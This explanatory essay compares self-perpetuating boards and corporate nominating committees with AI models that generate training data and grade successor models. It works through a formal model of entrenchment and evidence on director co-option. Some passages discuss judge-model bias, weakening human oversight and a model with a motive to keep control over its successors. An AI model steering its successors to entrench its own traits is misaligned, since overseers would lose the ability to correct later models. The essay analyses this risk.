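# When overseers choose their successors: self-perpetuating boards and AI models that help make the next model

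## What it means for overseers to choose their successors

In many of the boards of directors, councils and panels of trustees that oversee organisations, the sitting members choose who fills vacant seats. Something similar now happens in artificial intelligence, where developers use their current AI models to write training material for later models and to grade those models' answers. In both settings, an overseer has a say in who or what takes over its role. The overseer may know the job better than anyone else, but it may also pick the successor most like itself.

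Harvard University's senior governing board, the Harvard Corporation, elects its own new members. It dates from 1650, has 13 members and is responsible for the university's finances and general well-being. In March 2026 its members elected Sylvia Mathews Burwell, a former US health secretary, and Michael S. Chae, the chief financial officer of the investment firm Blackstone, to two of three vacant seats. The Harvard Gazette reported in *Two new Corporation members* (2026) that the choice also needed the consent of a second body, the Board of Overseers, whose president at the time was Burwell.

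Anthropic has written what it calls a constitution for its Claude AI models, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants them to have. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses this document to write practice conversations and model answers, and to produce "rankings of possible responses", all of which can be used to train future versions of Claude. When Claude ranks one answer above another and the trainers use that order, a present model helps determine what a later one is like. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

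### Entrenchment and drift

An *incumbent* is a person, body or AI model that holds an overseeing role and has a say in who or what holds it next. In *co-optation*, a body's existing members choose its new members. A *self-perpetuating board* is a board whose sitting members fill its vacancies, with no outside electorate. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, most nonprofit boards in the United States are self-perpetuating. State laws there generally let board members vote for themselves, though an organisation can set term limits or qualifications. The usual alternative is a voting membership that elects the directors.

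Many bodies also have a *nominating committee*, a part of the board or a separate group that proposes candidates for seats. The committee only proposes because US nonprofit law typically forbids a board to delegate the appointment to a committee, as *Beyond the Board* (2019) notes. Its proposals can still matter a great deal. Harvard's degree holders elect the Board of Overseers, and in 2025 they cast 39,725 ballots to choose among seven candidates. Harvard Gazette's *12 alumni elected to Harvard leadership boards* (2025) reports that an alumni committee with 13 voting members nominated all seven.

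The Harvard Corporation is a mixed case. It chooses its own new members, but the Overseers, whom the alumni elect, can refuse them. Their consent is an *outside check*, meaning a person, rule or measurement that bears on the choice of successor and that the incumbents do not control. How useful this check is depends on whether the Overseers would ever refuse a candidate, which a single approval does not show.

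Two things can go wrong when incumbents choose their successors. *Entrenchment* is when incumbents keep control, or preserve their own traits, by passing over better candidates. *Value drift* is when aims change gradually over successive generations without anyone deciding to change them. Either can occur without the other.

A hypothetical charity, founded to give children free violin lessons, has five trustees. In one version of its history, they re-elect each other for twenty years and turn away several applicants who would plainly have done the job better. They still spend 90% of the budget on lessons, as they did at the start. The board is entrenched, but its aims have not drifted.

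In another version, the charity drifts without entrenchment. It has strict term limits, one seat changes hands every year, and the trustees always pick the ablest applicant. Each newcomer happens to favor spending ten percentage points less on lessons, and ten more on concerts, than the person leaving. After twenty years every seat has changed hands four times, and the average trustee wants to spend 50% on lessons instead of 90%, even though the trustees never voted to turn a teaching charity into a concert promoter.

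The definition of entrenchment is hard to apply because it depends on whether there are "better candidates". Long service alone doesn't show entrenchment, since the incumbents may be the best people available. A reader wrote to Nonprofit Issues, a publication on nonprofit law, about a local organisation whose directors kept voting for each other year after year while it received public grants. The writer who replied said that a self-perpetuating board may certainly do this, and added that he or she did not favour term limits. The letter didn't contain enough information to tell whether those directors were entrenched or just good. To judge that, one would need to know who else was willing to serve and have some measure of quality that the directors had not chosen themselves.

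### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a huge collection of numbers set during training. Its *training pipeline* is the series of steps used to make it: collecting data, training, grading outputs, testing and deciding to release it.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens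 of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. To correct this, fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good behaviour. In one form, which a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center calls instruction tuning, the examples are many pairs of a task and a correct response. People used to write most of these responses, but *MAI-Thinking-1* describes fine-tuning a recent Microsoft model on "model-generated completions", which are answers that an AI model wrote.

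In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. An ordinary program can check a sum or a piece of code. For advice or essays, which no such program can check, developers have traditionally collected many human judgments and trained a separate scoring model on them. Many now use a *judge model*, an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other models.

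*ActReview* (2026) trains models to write useful peer reviews. A judge model receives a list of weighted requirements (a rubric) and gives the answer a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on each. Software rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes their weighted average. Suppose accuracy has weight 3 and clarity has weight 1, and an answer gets 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity. If a 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 1, the reward is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / 4, or about 0.81.

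What happens to that number next matters for the whole subject. DeepSeek and many others use a method called GRPO, which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt. The strength of the push on answer i is roughly

(rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two about as likely as before. If a judge model scores every answer too high by the same amount, the extra cancels out and doesn't affect training. But adding 0.1 only to answers in a particular style changes the result at every prompt where the answers differ in that style.

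Evaluation and release come last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of how much the model could help with weapons and hacking, how it behaves as an agent, and how far it could replace the company's own researchers. Outside testers also examined the last question and reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's. Anthropic then decided to deploy the model and chose the safeguards for it.

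### Four places where a current model has a say

A *successor model* is a later model whose data, grading, tests or code an earlier model helped to produce.

**Data.** This category includes Claude's practice conversations, Microsoft's fine-tuning answers, and practice tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a closed workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, describes an employee at a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to make around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments for future models, far more than he could have made by himself. Judge models also filter training data on a massive scale, so a current model influences what is left out of a later model's training data.

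Some developers restrict the use of model-written text in training. DeepSeek removes batches of auto-generated web text from its pretraining data to reduce the risk of model collapse, a decline in quality and variety when models learn from other models' output. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* rejects training on the outputs of other companies' models, arguing that an imitator stays tied to its teacher's design choices. This restriction covers only other companies' models, and Microsoft did use model-written answers to fine-tune MAI-Thinking-1. But its argument would seem to apply to a teacher from the same company too.

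**Grades.** Designs differ in whether the judge model is also trained. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the judge frozen and trains only the model that writes the answers. A model from a different developer then does the final scoring. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has the model in training judge its own answers, and reinforcement learning improves both its answering and its judging. DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring" from this with only a small set of human annotations. That may well be right, but a judge that learns during training needs repeated examination, whereas a researcher can examine a frozen judge once and know what it will reward for the rest of the run.

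Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes several measurements in which one Claude model assesses another. In one, researchers used 129 moments when a human colleague had taken a detour and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's or the model's next step was better. The strongest model won 64% of the time. Because the judge might have favoured Claude's suggestions regardless of quality, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the human had made a strong move, and the models won only about 20% of the time. So the judge did not always favour Claude, though a test like this could miss a smaller bias.

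**Research and code.** By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, but people still choose the goals. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise says that staff at AI companies set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### A vote and a score

A trustee votes on a named person at a particular meeting, while a model usually shapes a score or a dataset, and people decide whether to release the finished product. Formally, a judge model is therefore more like a nominating committee, and the company's staff are like the board that must approve its choice.

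The comparison makes the AI case look better than it is in some respects. A board can read a shortlist of seven names, but no one can read every score in a long training run, and those scores have already changed the model's parameters by the time of the release decision. The judge model also helps to form the candidate, whereas board candidates come with views they formed elsewhere. And a trustee with odd tastes can be outvoted by her colleagues, while a single judge model may grade every answer on a given kind of task.

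In other respects, the AI case is easier to control. A developer can rerun a test with a different judge, retrain from an earlier version or discard the successor, none of which a university can do with a new trustee. But the developer will do these things only if somebody notices a reason to. If current models also run the tests that people use to decide whether to release the successor, human approval is a weaker check than it looks.

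Motive makes little difference here. A judge model that gives higher marks to familiar phrasing will preserve that phrasing whether or not it has goals. Trustees who sincerely try to pick the best person can likewise favor people like themselves, a tendency called *homophily*.

### The case for incumbents, and the worry

Incumbents know the job. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, and the Corporation's senior fellow, Penny Pritzker, praised Burwell's deep knowledge of the university and Chae's grasp of corporate governance. Burwell had sat on the Board of Overseers since 2023, and Chae on the board of the company that manages Harvard's investments, so colleagues had been able to watch them work and learn far more about them than an ordinary voter could from a short biography. A sceptic could reply that a search that rewards familiarity would turn up people like these, since both are Harvard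 graduates who were already serving on related boards.

Continuity is another benefit. When a body replaces two or three of its thirteen members at a time, the remaining members remember what it tried before and why.

Letting overseers choose their successors can also protect the mission. With an open electorate, any group that organises enough voters could take control of an endowment, and even a well-meaning outsider may have other plans for the money. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022), a guide for donors, warns that an expert who doesn't care about the donor's intentions might persuade the rest of the board to adopt an education policy contrary to them. It adds that relatives often do the same. The guide quotes Steve Moore of the Murdock Trust, who advises donors to choose trustees whose "philosophical DNA matches yours". This advice assumes that a founder's wishes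 should govern long after the founder has gone, which many people would dispute. Anyone who accepts that assumption has a strong reason to leave the choice of successors to people who share the mission.

Each of these arguments has a counterpart in AI. A model that already behaves roughly as its developer hopes can produce far more examples of that behaviour than any human staff could, and can apply one standard to all of them. It may also be good at correcting failures in other models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude, working autonomously, had trained models to do better on benchmarks for each of ten categories of failure, including deception and flattery, without degrading their other abilities. The benchmarks were public, so the evidence of success did not depend on Claude's opinion of its own work.

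Relying on trustees to protect a mission is a problem because they also interpret it. The guide for donors quotes the jurist Robert Bork, who asked trustees for self-discipline in serving the founder's moral purpose instead of their own. On a self-perpetuating board, nobody else can impose that discipline. If the trustees' interpretation has moved slightly away from the founder's purpose, they will look for successors who share their interpretation and think of this as loyalty, and the violin charity will keep moving towards concerts.

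Anthropic has raised a similar possibility about its own models. Today's models occasionally show misalignment, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend, and the company wrote that these rare cases "could compound as the models build their successors". Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected human oversight of AI research to decline as AI does more of it, partly because competition pushes companies to move fast. These are forecasts, and the mechanism behind them is hard to observe inside a company. The human equivalent can be modelled simply, as a set of members with known preferences who vote on each newcomer. Such a model can show how strongly members must prefer people like themselves before the body's makeup becomes fixed.

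## A formal model of members electing new members

The economists Moisson and Tirole (2026), in *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations*, analyse a body whose members want both able colleagues and colleagues like themselves. Even when the members are neither malicious nor foolish, a majority of them will sometimes turn down a better candidate to keep control of later appointments. The model can be used to calculate when this happens and to compare remedies, some of which make things worse.

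### Seats, candidates and votes

The body has N = 2k seats. Each period, a randomly chosen member leaves, and the remaining 2k − 1 members elect a replacement by majority vote. Every member belongs permanently to one of two groups, such as political parties, schools of thought or circles of friends. Each group has one candidate for the vacancy, and the voters can see each candidate's group and talent.

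A talented newcomer is worth s to every sitting member. A newcomer from a member's own group is worth an additional b to that member. Both values are totals over the time the two people can expect to serve together. Moisson and Tirole assume that s is greater than b, since otherwise the majority would always elect its own candidate.

The majority's candidate and the minority's candidate each have probability x of being the more talented, and they are equally talented with probability 1 − 2x. Members value a benefit one period from now at δ times the same benefit today. The discount factor δ accounts for both impatience and the chance that a member will have left by then.

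Members of the same group want the same things, so they vote together. Let M be the number of votes the majority has after the departure. The majority is *tight* when M = k, meaning it is only one vote ahead.

### Why a thin majority passes over the better candidate

Suppose the minority's candidate is the better one. By electing her, members of the majority gain s and give up b, but they also go into the next vote with one ally fewer. Rearranging Moisson and Tirole's central equation shows that the majority rejects her if

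s − b < δ × [ (M − 1) g_M + (N − 1 − M) g_{M+1} ] / (N − 1).

Here V_M is the total gain that a member whose group has M votes can expect from all future appointments, and g_M = V_M − V_{M−1} is the part of that gain added by the group's Mth vote. The right-hand side is the discounted value of having one more ally at the next vote, averaged over who might leave before then.

An extra ally is valuable because when candidates tie on talent, the group in control can elect its own without lowering quality. If x were 1/2, there would be no ties, so control would have no value and members would choose on merit whenever s exceeded b.

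A comfortable majority can elect the better outsider without losing control at the next vote, even if an ally then leaves, so it can wait until that vote to protect itself. Moisson and Tirole prove that in the basic model a majority therefore either always chooses on merit or does so except when the majority is tight. They call the second pattern basic entrenchment.

### A worked example with four seats

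Suppose one of the violin charity's four trustees has just left. Of the remaining three, two favour lessons and one favours concerts. The candidate who favours concerts is better than the one who favours lessons.

If the lessons trustees elect her, the board splits 2–2 and then somebody leaves. A lessons trustee who stays has a one in three chance of losing his only ally, which would put his side in the minority. If they elect the weaker lessons candidate, the board splits 3–1 and their side keeps control whoever leaves. A lessons trustee who stays will then be on a side with three votes with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3.

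Electing the better candidate also leaves the lessons side with two votes in two cases out of three. So the whole difference lies in the remaining third, when the side would have either three votes or one. Choosing on merit is stable if

s − b ≥ (δ/3)(V₃ − V₁).

To find V₃ − V₁, assume that both sides will choose on merit in future. A side with three votes gets its own candidate with probability 1 − x, and a side with one vote does so with probability x. In the current period the difference is therefore worth (1 − 2x)b, while the expected talent of the newcomer is the same in both cases. By the next vote, each side has moved to two votes with probability 2x/3 and otherwise has as many as before. This gives

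V₃ − V₁ = (1 − 2x)b + δ(1 − 2x/3)(V₃ − V₁).

Solving for V₃ − V₁ and substituting it into the condition for merit gives

s ≥ b[1 + δ(1 − 2x) / (3(1 − δ(1 − 2x/3)))].

The same condition follows from the four-seat equations that Moisson and Tirole give in their *Online Appendix for "Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations"*.

If x = 1/4 and δ = 0.72, then V₃ − V₁ is 1.25b and talent must be worth at least 1.3b. If δ is 0.36 instead, the threshold falls to about 1.09b. A trustee on a four-seat board has a 3/4 chance of keeping their seat at each departure, so these values of δ correspond to pure discount factors of 0.96 and 0.48. When s is 1.2b, the patient trustees reject the better candidate and the impatient ones elect her.

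Longer horizons therefore favour entrenchment, and Moisson and Tirole prove this for boards of any even size. This result is an argument for short terms of office, but term limits would also make departures predictable, whereas in the model nobody knows who will leave next.

Under basic entrenchment with x = 1/4, the four-seat board is tight at about 43% of its votes in the long run, and the outsider is the better candidate in a quarter of those votes. The weaker candidate therefore wins about 11% of all appointments. The better candidate wins the other 89%, so someone who looked only at those would think the board was choosing on merit.

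The threshold of 1.3b also depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the lessons trustees expect the concerts side to entrench itself once it gains control, losing control is much worse for them, because they may never get it back. The same equations then give a threshold of about 2.04b for patient trustees. When s is between 1.3b and 2.04b, both patterns are stable, because each side chooses on merit if it expects the other to and entrenches itself if it doesn't.

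Moisson and Tirole assume that members settle on merit whenever both patterns are possible, because all current members would be better off. This seems optimistic for a board whose factions already distrust each other. Such a board could stay entrenched even though every trustee would prefer to elect on merit.

### Buffers against losing control

In the basic model, a tight majority can always keep control by electing its own candidate. Real majorities are less secure because members fall ill or miss meetings, and a candidate who seemed loyal may support the other side.

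A majority that faces these risks has a reason to keep its lead well above one vote. It may begin to reject better outsiders while it still has votes to spare, building what Moisson and Tirole call a precautionary buffer. They show that if members miss votes independently of each other and s is only slightly above b, the majority rejects better outsiders whatever its size. A faction that can rely on its members to turn up may therefore choose more fairly than a disorganised one.

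Moisson and Tirole see a possible historical case in the US customs service. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required exams for some posts in the largest customs districts. Moreira and Pérez (2024) found that the people hired into those posts had better professional backgrounds, but that discriminatory hiring increased in posts exempt from the exams. This fits the idea of a buffer, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that officials who could no longer give their friends the posts with exams gave them exempt ones instead.

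### Unequal groups and unequal judgement

So far the two groups have cared equally about likeness. When one group cares more, it sets the standard for both.

Suppose that talent is worth 10 to everyone and that the patient trustees' thresholds of 1.3 and 2.04 apply. The concerts trustees value likeness at 9, so their ratio of talent to likeness is only 1.11, and they will entrench themselves if they gain control. If the lessons trustees value likeness at 6, their ratio is 1.67. They would choose on merit if they trusted the other side to do the same, but since they can't, they entrench themselves first. If they value likeness at only 4, their ratio is 2.5 and they choose on merit regardless. Because they do, they eventually lose control to the concerts trustees, who then keep it.

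Moisson and Tirole find the same with patience: the more patient group triggers the entrenchment.

Members may also be better at judging candidates of their own kind, as when an econometrician assesses another econometrician. Suppose each side can recognise talent only among its own candidates. Half of all candidates are talented, and x is still 1/4. When the lessons candidate is ordinary, the concerts candidate has an even chance of being talented, so her expected worth is s/2. If s is 1.5b, she is worth 0.75b, less than the b that the ordinary lessons candidate offers. The lessons trustees therefore never elect an outsider, although with full information they could have chosen on merit.

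The concerts trustee can't solve this problem by vouching for his side's candidate. His opinion matters only when the lessons candidate is ordinary, and in that case he would recommend his own side's candidate whether or not she was talented. Hard evidence such as a test score helps because it doesn't require trusting him.

### What the remedies do

The four-seat board can be used to test the remedies. As before, x = 1/4 and δ = 0.72. Here s = 1.04b, so talent matters only slightly more than likeness. Without any intervention, the board is entrenched, and 11% of appointments go to the weaker candidate.

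**Quotas.** Suppose a rule requires at least one trustee from each side. Control is then worth much less, because a side that holds all three remaining votes has to elect someone from the other side. Moisson and Tirole's equations, applied to this case, imply that the tight majority now chooses on merit. The quota dictates which side the new trustee comes from in one vote out of five, and in a quarter of those votes the excluded candidate was better. About 5% of appointments therefore go to the weaker candidate, less than half as many as without the quota.

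On a four-seat board, even a quota that makes the tight majority choose on merit improves the average appointment only if x is above 0.1. When x is lower, the outsider is rarely better, so the quota prevents few unfair rejections and the forced appointments do more harm. Moisson and Tirole also show that a quota too small to change the majority's behaviour lowers quality.

Blind selection hides which group a candidate belongs to, so voters can't favour their own. But voters also lose whatever they would have learned from meeting the candidates, so blind selection improves quality only if the body was already entrenched and the anonymous evidence is good. Moisson and Tirole cite Goldin and Rouse (2000), who found that blind auditions helped women win places in orchestras, where a performance behind a screen reveals much of what matters.

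A blind shortlist followed by open interviews is riskier. The shortlist may contain only outsiders, in which case even a tight majority has to elect one. To guard against this, the majority may build a buffer, and when s is close to b, it rejects better outsiders whenever it has the choice. Moisson and Tirole point to an experiment in which anonymous résumés led to more discrimination. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), who ran it, instead explained that the firms that volunteered were already well disposed towards minority applicants, and anonymity stopped them from making allowances. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a buffer.

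**Occasional overruling.** Suppose an outside authority learns the candidates' true quality in 40% of cases, and appoints the better one whenever the trustees have passed her over. Each intervention corrects a mistake. But the trustees can no longer be sure of keeping control when they are ahead 2–1, so they start rejecting better outsiders when they are ahead 3–0 as well, which they had no reason to do before.

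The trustees now back the weaker candidate in 25% of appointments. The authority reverses 40% of these decisions, so 15% of all appointments still go to the weaker candidate, compared with 11% when nobody intervened. Overruling has caused more discrimination in the trustees' decisions than it corrects.

In this example, overruling backfires only if the authority catches between about 28% and 57% of bad decisions. Below that range, the trustees don't build a buffer, and above it, the authority's corrections outweigh the harm. Overruling also stops backfiring if talent matters somewhat more. At s = 1.2b, an authority that catches 40% of bad decisions reduces the share of weaker appointments from 11% to about 7%. Moisson and Tirole prove that overruling backfires only when s is close to b, so their result is a reason to be careful with overruling but doesn't make a general case against it.

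**Rewards for quality.** A funder could instead pay each trustee a bonus for every talented colleague on the board. If the bonus raises the value of talent by a quarter, s rises from 1.04b to 1.3b and the trustees are willing to choose on merit. Because the majority keeps its power to choose, it could still secure control at 2–1 if it wanted to, so it has no reason to build a buffer at 3–0.

The authority could instead fine the trustees for passing over a better candidate. It would need the same information as it would for overruling them, but it would let the appointment stand. If the members of the majority share a fixed penalty, each pays less as their number grows, and Moisson and Tirole note that a large penalty of this kind may leave big majorities more tempted to discriminate than small ones.

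If public money is costly to raise, a bonus for electing talented members is not worth paying to a body that cares very little about talent, because it would have to be too large. Someone outside the body also has to measure talent, because trustees who judged it themselves could collect the bonus by calling their friends talented.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Real bodies often have more than two factions. Moisson and Tirole work through a case with a centre and two flanks, where the centre can hold power without a majority because the smaller flank supports it to keep the larger flank out. Entrenchment persists in this case but is harder to spot, since no single group appears to dominate.

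The assumption that members never change group is more restrictive. It rules out both persuasion and value drift, since the body can change only in the proportion of members in each group. Studying drift requires a formula that lets each newcomer differ slightly from the person who chose them.

The prediction that thin majorities discriminate most depends on each additional ally being worth no more than the one before. If a group with two-thirds of the seats can rewrite the rules, each additional ally becomes more valuable as the group approaches two-thirds, and a large majority may discriminate more than a thin one.

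Foresight matters even more, because members have a motive to keep control only if they think about later votes. If δ is 0, the threshold in the worked example falls to b, and a tight majority elects the better candidate whenever s is greater than b. A judge model that scores each answer without regard to later rounds has a δ of 0. It may still favor answers like its own, a bias that would correspond to b and that researchers can measure directly, but it would have no reason to build a buffer. A model that did care what its successors were like would have a δ above 0, and so a motive to keep control.

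Equal votes are also a simplification, since a chair or nominating committee may have more influence than its share of seats suggests. Requiring more than a simple majority can harm the minority it appears to protect. Moisson and Tirole consider a rule under which, if neither candidate gets enough votes, an outsider picks one at random. A majority below the required size then risks losing control, so when s is close to b it builds a buffer of its own members to get above that size.

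Finally, the basic model assumes that every candidate who wins accepts the seat. Moisson and Tirole (2026) drop this assumption in *Managing Diversity to Attract Talent*, and the majority may then choose to favour the minority. Suppose a founder is filling an entire organisation. Membership is worth 10 times the share of members who are talented, plus 6 times the share who belong to one's own group. Each group has enough talented people to fill 20% of the places, and they will join only if membership is worth at least 5.5 to them.

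If the founder fills all the other places with ordinary people from the majority, membership is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 to a talented person from the minority, who therefore declines. Giving another 5% of places to ordinary minority candidates raises this to 5.5, and the talented ones accept. Members of the majority also gain, since membership is worth 8.5 to them, compared with 8 in an organisation made up only of their own group. The need to attract people can therefore restrain favouritism without any rule. This restraint is weak when candidates have nowhere better to go, and Moisson and Tirole find that if an organisation's quality and diversity fall too far, both can keep declining.

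### When entrenchment does no harm

Moisson and Tirole find that choosing on merit produces more total benefit in the long run than basic entrenchment whenever s is greater than b. Members of an entrenched board have more allies on average, but allies benefit only their own side, while talented colleagues benefit everyone. Yet patient trustees in the worked example still entrench themselves when s is between b and 1.3b. Moisson and Tirole call this gap a collegial bias against meritocracy.

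If b is greater than s, the majority always elects its own candidate, and this makes the members as a whole better off. For example, friends who meet to play quartets may reasonably prefer a congenial cellist to a brilliant one. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a hospital board, because its decisions affect patients, who benefit from the members' talent but not from their friendships. Moisson and Tirole account for this by giving talent more weight in the social total than it has for the members.

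In the model, likeness has no value to outsiders, an omission that matters for the case in favour of incumbents. If trustees of the violin charity prefer candidates who believe in free lessons, and children get more lessons as a result, b benefits people beyond the board. Turning down a more accomplished candidate who wants to promote concerts might then be the right decision. Board minutes record neither s nor b, and even evidence from company boards can reveal them only indirectly, so the same votes could come from a board protecting its mission or one protecting its friends.

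## Company directors and nominating committees

The shareholders of a listed company leave its supervision to a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets their pay and decides when to replace them. The board is not legally self-perpetuating, because shareholders elect its members, but in practice the sitting directors nearly always decide who joins them. Listed companies have to publish their directors' names, their chief executives' pay and their financial results, so researchers can measure what happens after incumbents choose new members, which they can rarely do for a university or a charity.

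### How a director reaches the board

When a seat needs filling, the nominating committee looks for candidates, and the board proposes a list of names, called a slate, for the annual shareholders' meeting. Most shareholders vote by proxy, authorising someone at the meeting to cast their votes as marked on a card. *Does Shareholder Proxy Access Improve Firm Value?* (Becker, Bergstresser and Subramanian, 2010) explains that the company nominates exactly as many candidates as there are seats, for example seven for seven seats. In companies where the candidates with the most votes win, an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. Shareholders can withhold their votes in protest, but they can't elect someone who isn't standing.

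A shareholder may nominate a rival, but has to hire a firm to solicit votes, often pay for a public campaign, and file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The company repays these costs only if the challenger wins control of the board, while all shareholders share any benefit. An investor who owns 2% of a company and spends $5 million on a campaign would have to raise the company's value by $250 million to break even. So contests are rare, and the board's slate almost always wins.

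Some directors take their seats before any shareholder has voted on them. Yermack (2002), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, found that many outside directors of large US companies had been appointed partway through the year. As early as 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means wrote that managers who appoint the people holding the proxies "can virtually dictate their own successors", a line that Guo and Masulis (2019) quote in *Board Structure and Monitoring*.

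### Who suggests the names

Since 2003 the SEC has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. An independent director is, roughly, one who doesn't work for the company and has no significant business or family ties to it or its managers. In *Searching for Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025) looked for this information on 20,746 independent directors who joined US boards between 2010 and 2019. They found it for only 5,590, or 27%, which suggests that most companies ignore the rule.

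| Who recommended the director | Share of new independent directors | Of those with a direct tie to the board, share tied to the chief executive | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search firm | 42% | 70% | 38% |
| Sitting independent director | 29% | 49% | 30% |
| Chief executive or other executive | 20% | 84% | 24% |

Most of the remaining directors came through agreements with large shareholders or through mergers.

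Search firms seem to broaden the pool of candidates. 26% of the candidates they recommended had a direct tie to someone on the board, compared with 42% of those whom independent directors recommended. But when a search firm's candidate did have a tie, it was usually to the chief executive.

Ferri and colleagues found that candidates suggested by chief executives had no better executive experience than those suggested by independent directors, and less experience on boards. Share prices didn't respond more favourably to the appointment of chief executives' candidates, and these directors attracted more opposition from shareholders at re-election. Chief executives might have a good reason to suggest people, since they know many capable executives. But Ferri and colleagues think that this pattern fits chief executives choosing loyal directors better than it fits them using their contacts to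 find strong candidates.

They also warn against reading their results as causal. Chief executives recommend more directors at companies where they are already powerful, so their power could explain both the recommendation and what the director does later. Nobody can see the candidates the boards turned down. The missing 73% of disclosures would probably show more recommendations by chief executives, because companies have a reason not to disclose those.

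### When the chief executive helps to choose

In the 1990s a chief executive could sit on the nominating committee, and some companies had no such committee. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, used this variation to compare the appointments of 766 outside directors in the mid-1990s. The directors joined Fortune 500 companies other than financial firms and electric utilities.

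Companies appointed fewer independent directors and more "grey" ones when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or when there was no such committee. A grey director is an outsider with a conflict of interest, such as a consulting contract with the company or a relative among its top managers. Yermack later followed 734 of these outside directors, of whom 127 (17%) were grey at the start.

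The stock market responded less favourably even to appointments of formally independent directors when the chief executive had been involved in choosing them. According to an abstract of *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, these directors were also more likely to sit on many other boards, which would leave them less time for each. Investors apparently distinguished between directors who all counted legally as independent. But the companies being compared had organised themselves differently, and a domineering chief executive might explain both the chief executive's seat on the nominating committee and the market's scepticism.

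Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, took another approach, which doesn't require knowing who sat on which committee. For about 1,500 large and medium-sized US companies between 1996 and 2010, they calculated

co-option = (directors who joined after the chief executive took office) / (all directors).

A board can practise co-optation, choosing all its own members, and still have a co-option of zero if the chief executive arrived after the last of them. The measure is based on the idea that directors feel some loyalty to whoever was chief executive when they joined. Directors who were there earlier hired the chief executive and may feel freer to dismiss him or her.

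Average co-option, the share of directors who had joined under the current chief executive, was 0.47. Coles and colleagues found that boards with more co-option were less likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor share returns. When co-option rose by 0.32 from its average (one standard deviation), the link between returns and dismissal weakened by almost two-thirds. The same increase was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, and 3% more capital spending. The higher pay did not seem to be compensation for risk, since pay was no more closely tied to performance, and possibly less so.

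Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. Some of these people must have left for better jobs. But counting them as fired would tend to make the relationship between forced departures and performance look weaker, and the relationship they found was strong.

Co-opted independent directors were just as weak at monitoring as other co-opted directors. Independent directors held about 69% of seats on average, and this share stayed roughly constant however long the chief executive had been in office. But as some left and others replaced them under the same chief executive, more and more of the independent directors were co-opted. Once co-option was taken into account, the overall share of independent directors explained little about dismissals or pay. A board can therefore look equally independent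 from year to year while its oversight weakens.

Chief executives who last a long time accumulate co-opted directors automatically, and they may last because they are good at the job. This could also explain the findings, but Coles and colleagues got similar results after removing the part of co-option that length of service could predict. They also tested whether the newcomers' inexperience explained the results, and found that it did not.

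For firmer evidence, Coles and colleagues used the stock exchanges' requirement, first proposed in 2002, that most directors be independent. Companies that fell short generally added new independent directors, who necessarily joined under the current chief executive, so the rule raised co-option at companies that had not chosen to raise it. To allow for the other reforms of those years, they subtracted the change at companies that already met the requirement.

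The estimated effect on pay was almost four times as large as before and clearly distinguishable from zero. The effect on dismissals was in the same direction as before, but was only just significant by a lenient statistical test. There was no clear effect on capital spending. So the evidence that co-option has a causal effect is fairly good for pay and weaker for dismissals. Even the pay result depends on assuming that the rule caused the co-option at these companies from 2002 to 2010, although their boards must also have made many ordinary appointments in those nine years.

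Chief executives are only one influence on a board's structure. Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, followed companies from 1920 to 2011 and found that board independence rises when a new chief executive arrives and falls during that executive's tenure. This effect was small compared with how strongly a board's structure persisted from one year to the next.

### Replacing like with like

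Boards may keep the same demographic makeup partly because the people filling a vacancy look for someone of the same race or gender as the director who left. They may look for another Black director to replace a Black director, for example, or another white man to replace a white man. *Demographic "Stickiness"* (Chang and Kirgios, 2023) looks for this tendency in 2,163 appointments of US federal judges over 75 years, 5,616 appointments to the boards of large and medium-sized US companies from 2014 to 2019, and four experiments with 2,900 people in total.

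*When a Black Judge Retires, How Often Is the New Appointee Black?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2024) reports that white men replaced departing white male judges about 77% of the time and other departing judges 45% of the time. A Black judge's successor was Black in 25% of cases, compared with 7% for other judges. On company boards, a new director was about 10 percentage points more likely to be a white man when a white man had left, and 9 points more likely to be Black when a Black director had left.

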